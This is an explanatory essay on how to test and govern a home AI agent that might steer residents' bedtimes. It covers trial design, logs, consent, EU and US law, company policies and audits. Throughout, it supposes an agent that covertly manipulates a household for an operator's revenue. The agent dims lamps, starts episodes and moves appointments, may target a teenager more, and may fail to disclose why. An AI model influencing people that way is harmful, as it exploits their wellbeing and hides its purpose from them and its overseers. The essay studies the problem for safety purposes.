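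The trial should test the agent as the company sells it. It could also include a third condition, the same agent without the viewing incentive. Comparing the two versions of the agent would show what the incentive does, and comparing the version without it to the reference policy would show what the agent does anyway.

### How many homes the trial needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists (the trial's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard formula. With the effect size d, it becomes

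observations per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where an arm is one of the groups in the comparison. This assumes independent observations, as if every household-day came from a different home. But days in the same home resemble each other, since some people are early sleepers and others are night owls. If each household gets the agent or the reference policy for the whole trial, researchers have to multiply the result by

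design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

Here n is the number of days per household, and ρ is the correlation between days in the same household. With 30 days and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7. For d = 0.1, the trial then needs 1,570 × 9.7 = 15,229 household-days per arm, or about 508 households per arm.

| Effect size (d) | Change in bedtime | Independent observations per arm | Households per arm, for 30 days each |
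|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | about 23 minutes | 85 | 28 |
| 0.1 | about 5 minutes | 1,570 | 508 |
| 0.063 | about 3 minutes | 3,955 | 1,279 |

The largest effect is the average for published nudges before correction for publication bias, and the smallest is the corrected average for behavioural interventions in general. Neither comes from home agents, so they are only rough guides. The figures in minutes assume that bedtimes vary by 45 minutes within a typical home, as Nadia's do, which makes the standard deviation across all household-days about 54 minutes. A company that planned its trial around the uncorrected average would recruit 56 households and very probably miss a five-minute effect.

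Running the trial for longer barely helps. With 300 days per household instead of 30, the number needed for d = 0.1 falls only from 508 to 475 per arm, because extra days from the same people add little new information about how homes differ. The correlation between days in the same household matters much more, and nobody knows it in advance. If it were 0.5, a 30-day trial would need 812 households per arm. Rutterford and colleagues say that adjusting for each participant's starting level is arguably the most effective way to reduce the correlation, so researchers should record bedtimes for a couple of weeks before the agent is installed.

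Switching within each home reduces the numbers far more, because a night owl is a night owl under both conditions. Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design*, explain that the saving depends on two correlations, one between observations in the same period and one between observations in different periods. If ρ is the first and η the second, a trial with two periods of n days each needs

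households in total = (15.7 / d²) × [(1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n − η]

The table compares three designs for d = 0.1. Each household takes part for 30 days, and the effect is the same in every home.

| Design | Households in total |
|---|---|
| Agent or reference policy for all 30 days | 1,016 |
| One 15-day period of each, with ρ = 0.3 and η = 0.2 | 231 |
| Random switching from day to day, with all days equally correlated at 0.3 | 74 |

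Small errors in these assumptions can greatly change the number of households a study needs. If η were 0.25 instead of 0.2, the second design would need only 152 households. Researchers who guessed 0.25 when the true value was 0.2 would recruit far too few.

### Effects that last into the next day

Daily switching is easy to run, but it gives the right answer only if one day's conditions don't affect the next. Suppose the agent makes Nadia go to bed 10 minutes later, and the next evening she is tired and goes to bed 6 minutes earlier than she otherwise would. If the agent ran every day, she would go to bed only 4 minutes later on average. But a trial with daily switching would give an estimate of 10 minutes, because agent days and reference days are equally likely to follow an agent day, so the effect of tiredness cancels out when they are compared.

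Habits produce the opposite error. If the agent delays her bedtime by 4 minutes on the day it acts, and by another 6 the next day because she wants to continue the series, its full effect is 10 minutes, but the daily comparison captures only 4.

Researchers can detect short carry-over by splitting the reference days into those that followed an agent day and those that followed another reference day. If Nadia's bedtimes differ between the two groups, the previous day's condition is still affecting her. To deal with this, Missault, Masoero and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation*, count only observations that follow enough time under the same condition. In both of Nadia's examples, this means counting only agent days that follow agent days and reference days that follow reference days, which gives the correct answer.

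Excluding days that may still show effects of the previous condition discards a lot of data. If effects last two days, a day counts only when it and the two days before it had the same condition. If a coin flip sets the condition each day, one day in four counts on average. If the coin is flipped weekly instead, at least five days in seven count, but there are fewer switches to balance out holidays and busy weeks at work. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) treats this trade-off as central to such experiments and makes the length of each run something for researchers to design.

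Switching a home agent between policies within a month cannot measure a habit that takes a year to form. Keeping each household on one policy would also miss the habit if the trial ended too early. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) reports a field experiment that ranked podcasts by how much long-term listening they would produce. In week 8, listening was 1.7% higher than in the control group, and according to the paper, early measurements could severely underestimate such effects. A sensible trial of a home agent would use daily switching in a small group to measure immediate effects, and keep a larger group of whole households on one policy for many months.

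### Several people in one home

The trial randomises households rather than people. If Nadia shared her flat with a teenage son, researchers couldn't give her the agent and him the reference policy on the same evening. The usual solution, which Missault and colleagues explain for competing products, is to group the units that affect each other and randomise whole groups.

Researchers should still measure outcomes for each person. If the agent sends Nadia to bed 20 minutes earlier and keeps her son up 20 minutes later, the household's average change is zero. Sleep-tracking wristbands for each resident would show the two effects, and overrides in opposite directions could also be a sign of them. Researchers should report effects on the person who set up the agent separately from effects on everyone else, since the others didn't choose to have it.

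Some households will also have guests, shared custody or a partner who stays over at weekends. Leaving out evenings with guests could hide part of the agent's influence if it behaves differently when they are present. It would be better to keep those evenings in the main analysis and check separately whether they change the result.

### Choosing a reference policy

No way of setting up a home is neutral. *Constructive Alignment* argues more generally that every design of an interactive system makes some actions easier and others harder. The choice of reference policy therefore slightly changes what we measure.

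| Reference policy | What the comparison measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The household's settings from before the agent arrived | The effect of having the agent | They may suit another season, or be a manufacturer's defaults |
| Random choices among settings the residents accept | The effect of the agent's selection | Few people would run a home this way |
| An earlier version of the agent | The effect of recent changes | It hides influence the earlier version already had |
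| The same agent without the incentive | The effect of the incentive | It hides habits learned in training |

Carroll and colleagues used the random option in their 2022 simulation and acknowledge that it will flag some harmless systems. A difference from the reference policy is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the agent has done anything wrong.

The choice of reference policy can affect the result more than the agent does. Suppose people go to bed at 11:52 pm with the agent, at 11:45 with their old settings and autoplay on, and at 11:20 with the same settings and autoplay off. The agent delays bedtime by 7 minutes or by 32, depending on the comparison. A company would prefer the 7-minute figure. Researchers should choose the main reference policy before the trial starts, publish the choice, and test at least one alternative.

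### Actions that matter only together

Dimming the lamps might delay bedtime by one minute, warming the living room might add another minute, and starting the next episode might add two. A trial with independent observations would need about 45,000 household-days per arm to detect a one-minute effect. Researchers who test each action in a smaller trial might find nothing and wrongly conclude that the agent is harmless. The actions could also reinforce each other, for example if dim light makes a resident drowsy only when the room is warm.

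With this problem, the whole agent would have a clear effect, but no single action would have a detectable one. Finding it requires testing all the actions together. *CAVEAT*'s simulated shops, for example, have a matched control version with all eight steering mechanisms switched off.

Netflix does something similar with real customers. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analysed a holdback test on 8,559,252 subscribers. For 60 days in early 2025, one group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement the company released. Together, the improvements increased viewing by 0.37%, or about 27 seconds a day for someone who watches two hours daily, and the share of viewing sessions that began with a recommended title by 0.5%.

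People finished more titles and gave more positive ratings in total, but the share of ratings that were positive fell slightly, so it isn't clear that the extra viewing was better. Aridor and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix during the project, think people may have been adding titles they cared about less, while the average quality of the match stayed about the same. The test doesn't show whether anyone lost sleep. It also measures only two months of changes, so it doesn't capture the total influence of Netflix's recommender. But it shows that a company can withhold many small changes from a group of customers and measure their combined effect. A company that operates home agents could do the same, with bedtime as one of the outcomes.

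Finding out which of an agent's actions influence people is harder than measuring the agent's overall effect. To test whether dimming the lights has an effect only in a warm room, researchers would need evenings with both dimming and warming, with each one alone, and with neither. Detecting this dependence takes about four times as many observations as detecting a single action's effect of the same size. A practical approach is to test the whole agent first, and test its actions separately only if the overall effect is large enough to matter.

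### Step 3: ask whether people would have chosen it

A later bedtime isn't necessarily bad, since Nadia may have wanted more evenings with a good series. The last step is therefore to show people what the agent did and ask whether they would have chosen it. They should see the pattern as well as the individual actions, for example, "On agent evenings, the living room was darker and 2°C warmer than usual, and you went to bed 12 minutes later."

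Asking people whether the agent influenced them would be much less useful than comparing their bedtimes. In *First Impressions* (2026), people used AI summaries alongside other users' reviews. The summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as people ranked them as such. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on personalised AI advice, found that people's behaviour changed while their opinion of the agent stayed largely the same. One kind of personalisation did make people feel more influenced, so self-reports have some value, but they can't replace the bedtime comparison. Both experiments used text, and people may find it even harder to notice when an agent influences them through a lamp.

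Living with the agent may influence even a well-informed answer. If Nadia has spent a month getting used to warm, dim evenings, the agent may have caused her approval of them. Carroll and colleagues found this problem with judging an agent by a person's final preferences. *Constructive Alignment* cites experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preference was weak. Many people probably have only weak preferences about how bright their lamps are.

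Hindsight can also distort Nadia's answer, because she may judge how things turned out instead of what she would have agreed to beforehand. If she loved the series, she may say she would have chosen the late nights, even though she would have refused them in advance. If she was tired at work and missed a deadline, she may reject an arrangement she would have accepted.

Researchers can measure these problems, though they can't remove them. Before the trial, they would ask a random half of participants what they want from their evenings and which changes they would allow. They would then show the same record of an agent's evenings to people who lived with the agent and to people who had only the reference policy. If 70% of those who lived with the agent would choose those evenings, but only 45% of the others would, living with the agent seems to have raised approval by 25 percentage points.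 Researchers couldn't tell from these figures whether people had discovered that they like warm, dim evenings or had just got used to them.

The researchers ask only half of the participants in advance because the question itself can change behaviour. Someone who has just said she wants to be in bed by eleven may start watching the clock. By comparing the bedtimes of the two halves, the researchers can estimate the effect of the question.

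The questions should also cover what people want to want. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) give the example of someone who enjoys a film but wishes she didn't. They argue that comparing a person's new tastes with a neutral baseline can't show whether the change was welcome, and suggest that a system ask for consent before changing someone's preferences. People's wishes about their own tastes tend to be more stable than the tastes themselves, so they are a better standard for a trial that lasts months. But Ashton and Franklin point out that a system might learn to change those wishes too.

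The three steps are most informative together. If the incentive makes the agent dim the lamps more, bedtimes move later, and most people reject the result both before and after the trial, that is strong evidence of unwanted steering. If bedtimes move later but the incentive doesn't change the agent's behaviour, the cause may be a habit from training or just a more comfortable living room. If the incentive changes the agent's behaviour but nobody's bedtime moves, the attempt has failed for now, though a later version might succeed. If approval is low before the trial and high after it, it remains unclear whether the steering was unwanted, and a company shouldn't report only the later figure.

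### What the logs must hold

To carry out this analysis, an investigator would need the following for each household:

- every moment when the agent could have acted, including those when it did nothing
- the information the agent had at that moment, including its stored notes about the residents
- whether the agent or the reference policy was in charge, and how likely that assignment was
- what the reference policy would have done in the same situation
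- the version of the model and the operator's instructions
- who or what changed each device, so that a resident's choice doesn't look like the agent's
- overrides and complaints, including those made by phone or email
- bedtimes and viewing times from independent sensors

Suppose the software records a decision for each of the three systems every 15 minutes from six in the evening until midnight. That makes 72 decisions an evening and 2,160 over 30 days for each household. A trial with 1,016 households would produce about 2.2 million records. These would be easy to store, but they would show when people are at home, when they sleep, and who stays over.

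Jenkins and colleagues describe this as a paradox of accountability, because the records that make an agent traceable can become surveillance. They suggest layered records, role-based access, cryptographic checks that nobody has altered the log, and different storage periods for routine data and evidence. In the home trial, an outside group could hold the detailed log and give the company only averages. Most analyses need only a bedtime, so the wristband could calculate it and discard the minute-by-minute record of movement. Investigators could keep the full record for a small random sample of evenings and for any evening that a resident complains about.

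The agent shouldn't be able to read the trial's records. If it could read the wristband data, it could learn which of its actions keep each person awake, and the trial would give it a new way to influence them.

### Consent when the purpose affects the result

Telling participants each evening that the lamps might be keeping them up would change how they behave. Researchers can instead explain beforehand that a system will adjust the lights, heating and television within stated limits, that on some days it may favour longer viewing, and that participants will learn which days only at the end. This is less natural than the thermostat experiment at the University of Delaware, which students heard about only afterwards, but it gives people a chance to refuse. Every adult in the home should consent separately, and children should take part only with a parent's permission and their own agreement.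 Anyone should be able to switch to the reference policy at any time without giving a reason.

Akbulut and colleagues ran their manipulation experiments under an internal review board and ended them with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that participants had understood. They considered it indefensible to cause real harm for an experiment, so they kept the stakes small. A home trial can't limit harm by using imaginary money, because participants could actually lose sleep. It should exclude people for whom tiredness is dangerous, such as long-distance drivers, and keep the heating within a safe range.

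The study also needs a rule for stopping early. The software could switch a household to the reference policy permanently if anyone's sleep fell by more than 30 minutes a night, averaged over a week. Those households would probably be the ones the agent affected most, so dropping them from the results would make the agent look safer than it is. Researchers should keep them in the analysis under their original assignment and report how many households the software switched.

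## Laws, company policies and device permissions: what they cover

If a trial showed that an agent changes people's evenings, the law, the model company's policies and the permissions residents have granted would determine whether anyone had to stop it. Suppose Nadia shares her flat with her 15-year-old son, and the operator of their agent earns more when the household watches more. The agent dims the living-room lamps when a new episode is waiting, lets the next episode start automatically, and moves early appointments to later in the day. They go to bed 12 minutes later on average, and nobody has told them why. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on a case like this, so how the rules would apply is open to interpretation.

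### The European ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI outright, and two of those bans concern manipulation. They have applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(a) does not mention conversation, so it can apply to a system that acts only through devices. A regulator would have to establish four things:

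1. **Technique:** the system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. **Distortion:** its aim or its effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour.
3. **Impaired decision:** it does this by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that she decides something she otherwise wouldn't have.
4. **Harm:** the result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

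The lamps are probably not subliminal, since anyone can see that the room has gone darker, but they could still be manipulative. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 give the example of background sounds or images that alter a person's mood, and dim light is similar. The word "purposefully" in the Act probably doesn't excuse an agent that picked up the habit in training, because the guidelines take account of systems that learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it. Autoplay is less likely to count as manipulative, since the Act's preamble says that common and lawful commercial practices are not manipulative in themselves.

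Distortion is easier to show, because an effect is enough and a randomised trial could measure it. The third element is harder to show, because Nadia may stay on the sofa until midnight without deciding anything, and it is unclear whether failing to get up counts as a decision under the Act.

The case would most likely fail on harm, because few doctors would call 12 minutes a night significant. Those minutes do add up to 73 hours a year, and the preamble includes harm that accumulates over time. The guidelines also consider how severe, lasting and widespread the harm is, and how vulnerable the people are. But a regulator who looked only at the average could miss households with a much stronger claim. If one household in ten loses two hours a night and the others lose nothing, the average is also 12 minutes.

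Article 5(1)(b) may fit the case of Nadia's son better. It bans AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and it requires neither a manipulative technique nor an impaired decision. One example in the guidelines is a game that uses unpredictable rewards to keep children playing. If the agent had learned that the boy is easier to keep awake than his mother, and dimmed the lamps more often when he was alone, this ban could apply. It would still require material distortion of his behaviour and significant harm. Nadia's tiredness after a long day at work isn't a listed vulnerability, although it may be what the agent exploits most.

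### Platforms, interfaces and older consumer law

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Many concerns about autoplay fit that description, but the article applies only to online platforms, which store their users' content and spread it to the public. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that the article also excludes practices already covered by consumer or data-protection law. A service that streams its own series is not an online platform, and a home agent probably isn't either. If the agent played videos from a video-sharing site, Article 25 would apply to the site but not to the agent. A lamp is not an online interface, which the law defines as software such as a website or an app.

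The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an older law from 2005, reaches further. It covers unfair practices before, during and after a transaction by any trader that targets consumers in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It applies whether or not a practice involves an interface. A practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to distort, the economic behaviour of the average consumer, and the test doesn't require significant harm.

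The directive protects "transactional decisions", and Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that interpretations of it have come to include the decision to continue using a service. A company that dimmed people's lamps to get them to watch more television could therefore break the directive, even though legislators wrote it before smart lamps existed. A regulator would have to prove this case by case, and Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that such complex assessments have done little to stop deceptive design. Domínguez de Olazábal works for European Digital Rights, which campaigns for stronger rules.

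### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a Digital Fairness Act. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text before it becomes law. The rules would apply 12 months after entering into force. In some large cross-border cases, the Commission could investigate companies itself and fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

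It and the EU KIDS Act, proposed in September, would also be the first EU legislation to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). Different provisions would apply to different parts of Nadia's evening.

| Proposed rule | What it does | Likely reach in Nadia's flat |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Bans online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate people or materially distort their economic behaviour | The agent's dashboard and the television's menus, but probably not the lamps |
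| Article 17 | Mainly requires a way to turn off addictive features such as autoplay | The next episode |
| Article 26 | Governs software that makes contracts for consumers | The coffee order, and perhaps an appointment with a cancellation fee |
| General ban carried over from the directive | Bans unfair commercial practices, online or offline | Possibly all of it, including the lamps, if a regulator can prove its case |

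Article 10 has broad wording similar to that of Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but it would bind every trader with an online interface. The proposal also lists ten dark patterns that would be illegal in all circumstances, including sending fake notifications, making it deliberately complicated to refuse, and repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision. An agent that kept restarting autoplay after Nadia had turned it off might come close to the last of these, but dimming a lamp doesn't resemble any of the ten.

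Article 17 is the most disputed part for an agent like hers. The Commission considered requiring attention-maximising features to be off by default for everyone, but Domínguez de Olazábal reports that it rejected this partly out of concern for business models and consumers' experience. In the consultation, 58% of people who supported EU action on addictive design preferred having to opt in. Evidence on defaults suggests that most people would keep whichever setting they started with, so the choice of default matters a great deal. An off switch would also do little for someone who doesn't know which feature is keeping her up.

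Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether an addictive feature might already be illegal as manipulation even if people can turn it off, and wants the text to settle this. If it doesn't, a company could defend itself by pointing to the off switch in its settings menu and arguing that people who stayed up late using the feature chose to.

Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that new rules are unnecessary because existing EU law already addresses these harms, according to EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. For the lamps, they may be partly right, because the general ban already exists. But a rule that could apply is a weak deterrent if nobody enforces it. The policy brief *Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026) counters that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement, which is a reason to expect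 more of them under the present rules.

The proposal would also change who counts as vulnerable. The present directive lists infirmity, age and credulity. The new wording adds any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a person's judgement. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that circumstances can make people vulnerable. Exhaustion might qualify in theory, but ordinary tiredness is unlikely to be grave enough, even though an agent could exploit it on hundreds of days.

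### American rules

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5. The main federal law is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh that injury.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long held that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial, which favours a case about millions of people sleeping slightly less. But the agency usually looks for losses of money or risks to health, and it is wary of subjective harm. Whether residents could reasonably avoid the injury would depend on what they knew. Nadia can turn the lamps up with one tap, but she has no reason to if she thinks the agent is saving electricity. The operator would argue that the extra episode benefited her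 because she enjoyed it.

The largest dark-pattern case so far concerned Amazon Prime. The FTC sued in 2023, alleging that Amazon had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to leave. To cancel online, subscribers had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. In September 2025 Amazon agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $2.5 billion: a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion for refunds. It also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

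The cancellation process influenced people through the effort it required, so the case shows that American law can cover more than false statements. The case relied partly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires clear terms, informed consent and a simple way to stop recurring charges. That law would help if Nadia's agent signed her up for a streaming service, but it doesn't cover an extra hour spent on a service she already pays for.

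An earlier settlement is closer to influence without words. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed in 2022 to pay $245 million after the FTC alleged that the game's button layout led players to buy things by accident. Players could be charged while trying to wake the game from sleep mode, even though no message had misled them. But these charges appeared on bank statements, which made the harm far easier to prove than lost sleep.

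State laws fill few of the gaps. California's privacy law defines a dark pattern as a user interface with the substantial effect of impairing people's autonomy or choice, but uses the definition mainly to decide whether they validly consented to the use of their data. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, has a section on manipulating human behaviour, but that section covers only systems intended to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. New York's law on addictive feeds restricts overnight notifications to minors. It could stop a social media company from messaging Nadia's son at one in the morning, but it wouldn't stop an agent from dimming his lamp.

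In 2026, a US federal appeals court vacated an injunction that Amazon had obtained against Comet, Perplexity's shopping agent. The court held, on the record before it, that the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems, according to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). This treats the agent as the user's tool, which makes sense when it follows her instructions but is less convincing when it also changes what she does.

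### What company policies cover

Developers also have their own rules, which matter because developers can act before a regulator does. They revise these rules often, so the dates are important.

| Document | What it covers | Would it reach the lamps? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) | Strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Possibly, if one model steered very many homes |
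| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm | Very unlikely |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | No |
| OpenAI's usage policies (October 2025) | Use of its services to manipulate or deceive people or exploit their vulnerabilities | Yes, if an operator did it on purpose |
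| Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) | Influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's rational agency | Yes, on its wording |

The code of practice is voluntary, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all signed it. Its definition includes personalised targeting alongside persuasion and deception, and an agent that learned when to dim each person's lamps would be targeting them individually. But the code emphasises influence over several turns of conversation, so a company could comply by testing only conversations and not how its agent uses devices.

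Google DeepMind's threshold is about misuse of a model and severe harm, so it would not cover a habit an agent picked up by accident in training. That scope is reasonable for a framework about catastrophes, but it means that a passing result is not evidence that a model doesn't steer people at home.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and left the subject to its other policies. One of these, the Model Spec, describes how OpenAI's models should behave and prohibits them from pursuing their own agenda by steering users. The rule's text does not limit it to steering through words, although the examples are mostly about what a model tells people.

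Anthropic's constitution, which the company uses in training, says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. An agent that dimmed the lamps to get people to watch more would fail this test, but one that dimmed them out of an unrecognised habit from training might pass, because it could sincerely report that it was setting the lamps for the evening. None of these documents sets a numerical limit on how far an agent may shift someone's routine, so an outside investigator couldn't use them to decide whether a 12-minute shift is too much.

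### Permissions that follow the device

Residents decide what an agent may control by setting permissions, which are organised around devices and physical danger. Google Home, for example, keeps agents from unlocking doors but lets them dim lamps. The device is a poor guide to the risk of influence, since an agent can use the same lamp to help someone read or to keep her on the sofa.

The larger gap is that each consent screen describes one kind of access, and none describes what an agent could do with several combined. Nadia might reasonably allow one agent to control the lights, another to play television and a third to manage her calendar. If a single agent has all three permissions, it can dim the room, start the episode and remove the early appointment that would have given her a reason to go to bed.

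Permissions could instead limit what information an agent may use for each action. If the software that sets the lamps has no access to whether an episode is waiting, it can't dim them more on those evenings. This would be easier to enforce than a rule about motives, because a home system can block a data feed but can't detect an agent's intentions. But Nadia may want the lights to dim when she starts a film, which the limit could prevent, and the agent could often guess from the time of day that she was watching. A platform could also warn users when one agent has access to several things that affect the same routine, such as sleep, though someone would have to decide which routines need a warning.

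### Does it help to tell people?

Disclosure is the most common remedy, and several experiments have tested whether it weakens a nudge. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, George Loewenstein, Cindy Bryce and colleagues (2015) had people fill in a hypothetical form about end-of-life medical care, with either comfort or prolonging life preselected. Telling people that the researchers had set a default, and that they could change it, did little to reduce its influence. In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018) gave people €10 and set a default of donating €8 to climate protection. The default raised donations, and explaining its purpose did not detectably weaken the effect.

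*Ethically Deployed Defaults* (2016), by Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Ruth Pogacar, also found that disclosure left the effect of defaults largely in place. Prompting people to work out their own preferences reduced it more. That fits the findings from Afghanistan, where almost nobody changed their savings rate after a text message about it, but some did after a consultation. Nadia can learn from a notice that she has a decision to make, but she still has to work out what she prefers.

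In all of these experiments, people saw a choice on a form or a screen, so someone may respond differently to a notice about her lamps. The content of the notice probably matters too. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, the warnings that weakened a chatbot's influence explained its possible goal. Nadia can already see that the lamps are at 30%, but she would have a reason to object if the notice added "because people watch longer in dim light, and we earn more when you do."

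Some proposals would make the influence itself easier to recognise. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) discusses glasses that add artificial objects to what a person sees. Advertisers could use them to show the wearer an artificial passer-by in her favourite team's shirt, advertising a bar down the street. Rosenberg suggests that sponsored objects should have to glow or shimmer so that nobody mistakes them for real ones, and that simulated salespeople should announce when they are promoting something and for whom. This works for objects that have a real counterpart, but lights dimmed for a sponsor look the same as lights dimmed for any other reason, so a home would need a record or a message instead.

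Disclosure can be worthwhile even if it doesn't change behaviour. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (Dung, 2025) reviews six common objections to nudging, one of which is that it escapes people's control because it is not transparent. A notice answers that objection. If Nadia knows why the lamps are dim and leaves them alone because she likes the evening, it is no problem that the nudge still works.

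### Limits that the user sets

Consumers could also set limits in advance under Article 26 of the Digital Fairness Act. The first time they use an agent, they would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, none, or only those that meet their own criteria, such as a price above a certain amount. They could change this choice at any time. The Act's definition of an agent doesn't depend on the definition in the AI Act. Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the law firm Bristows thinks it may therefore also cover simple rule-based shopping tools.

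Asking people to confirm each action suits purchases because they are fairly rare. It would not work for lamps, because an agent might make dozens of lighting decisions in an evening. People who had to approve each one would soon approve everything, as many do with cookie banners. Domínguez de Olazábal also uses the cookie banner comparison when discussing off switches.

*Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) proposes a gentler version for AI that works with augmented reality. In one design, a calendar highlights weeks of rest and asks for confirmation only before a person overrides them. In another, an agent carries out tasks after a person approves them, and the results can be reversed. Nadia could use the same idea by telling the agent to ask before it plays anything after 10:30 or moves an appointment. *Self++* is a design blueprint, so it doesn't show whether people would keep such limits or whether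 the limits would change their evenings.

Limits on individual settings are also easy to get around. If the lamps may not go below 40%, an agent can hold them at 41% and warm the room. A limit on the outcome is harder to evade. For example, the agent could be required to return to the old settings and ask if bedtimes drift by more than ten minutes over a month. But the household would have to record when everyone sleeps, and the limit could block a change Nadia wanted. A limit she set in October may also be wrong for her by March. Carroll and colleagues raised the same problem with judging an agent by a person's initial preferences.

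### Duties of loyalty

The law could require the agent's provider to put Nadia's interests first, so that she doesn't have to police the agent herself. Article 26(4)(b) of the Digital Fairness Act goes part of the way. If the provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest involving the merchant, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if she has told it to buy without asking. An article by lawyers at William Fry, published by Legal 500, describes the clause as a duty of loyalty written as a product specification. An agent funded by subscriptions could buy coffee without asking, while one funded by commissions would have to ask each time it had a conflict.

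This would work well for a coffee brand that paid for its place in Nadia's kitchen. It would not cover the lamps, because the duty applies only when there is a contract, and darkening the room doesn't involve one. It would also not cover steering that came from training, where there is no payment to disclose.

A general duty of loyalty would be broader. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued that companies holding a lot of personal data should owe their users duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Lina Khan and David Pozen, in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), reply that a company whose profits depend on users' attention can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders, and that the duty might mainly improve such companies' reputations. Their objection is strong against an operator paid by the viewing hour and weaker against one that charges a flat fee, though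 a flat-fee operator still wants people to renew.

Under a duty of loyalty, someone also has to decide what Nadia's interests are. If she wants both to watch another episode tonight and to be rested tomorrow, a loyal agent has to choose which wish to favor, and a court would struggle to review that choice every evening.

### Outside audit

The other remedies depend on whether someone can check what the agent does. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit, though it doesn't cover home agents. An audit of a home agent could use the same logs and trials that are needed to measure the agent fairly. Of these remedies, only an audit could find steering that the operator didn't know about.

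Once the influence is found, someone still has to correct it. Jenkins and colleagues list what effective oversight needs: the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating and correcting problems. In Nadia's case, these are split among different people. She can turn up the lamps but doesn't know why they are dim. The operator has the records but earns more if it does nothing. The model's developer could retrain the agent but may never see the logs from her living room. An auditor can help only if the law gives it access to the records and gives somebody the authority to act on its findings.

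Jenkins and colleagues also argue that manipulation should count as a breach, like a security failure, and that certification may have to continue after a product's release. An agent that passed could behave differently after an update or after a household connects a new device. Repeated audits are expensive, and auditors who depend on the companies they examine have a reason to be lenient. A sensible compromise would require full trials only from operators that serve very many households, where even a small shift affects a lot of people.

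### Whether AI-scale nudging erodes self-direction

An older dispute underlies these remedies, about whether it is wrong to arrange people's choices at all. Cass Sunstein argues in *The Ethics of Influence* (2016) that there is no point in wishing choice architecture away, because it is inevitable. Someone has to decide, for example, whether new workers start in the pension plan or outside it. Many nudges also help people do what they already want, as automatic enrolment did for workers who meant to save more. But Sunstein considers nudges with illicit ends unacceptable, and he says officials owe citizens transparency.

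Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, disputes the claim that steering people's choices is inevitable. Every choice has some setting, but that doesn't mean someone has to design the setting to produce a particular result. Many old cities, for example, have layouts that grew without a planner, and calling that growth "urban planning" would stretch the term. Koralus adds that framing effects are hard to find and that experience weakens some of them, so many choices come out much the same however anyone presents them.

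The larger worry is the scale of this influence. Koralus describes a dilemma in which people who refuse AI help may be overwhelmed by complicated decisions, while those who accept it may find that their priorities are no longer their own. If a few AI systems frame most choices for most people, society could also lose the variety of individual experiments that helps people correct their mistakes. Koralus calls the result "autocomplete for life" and warns of a soft totalitarianism.

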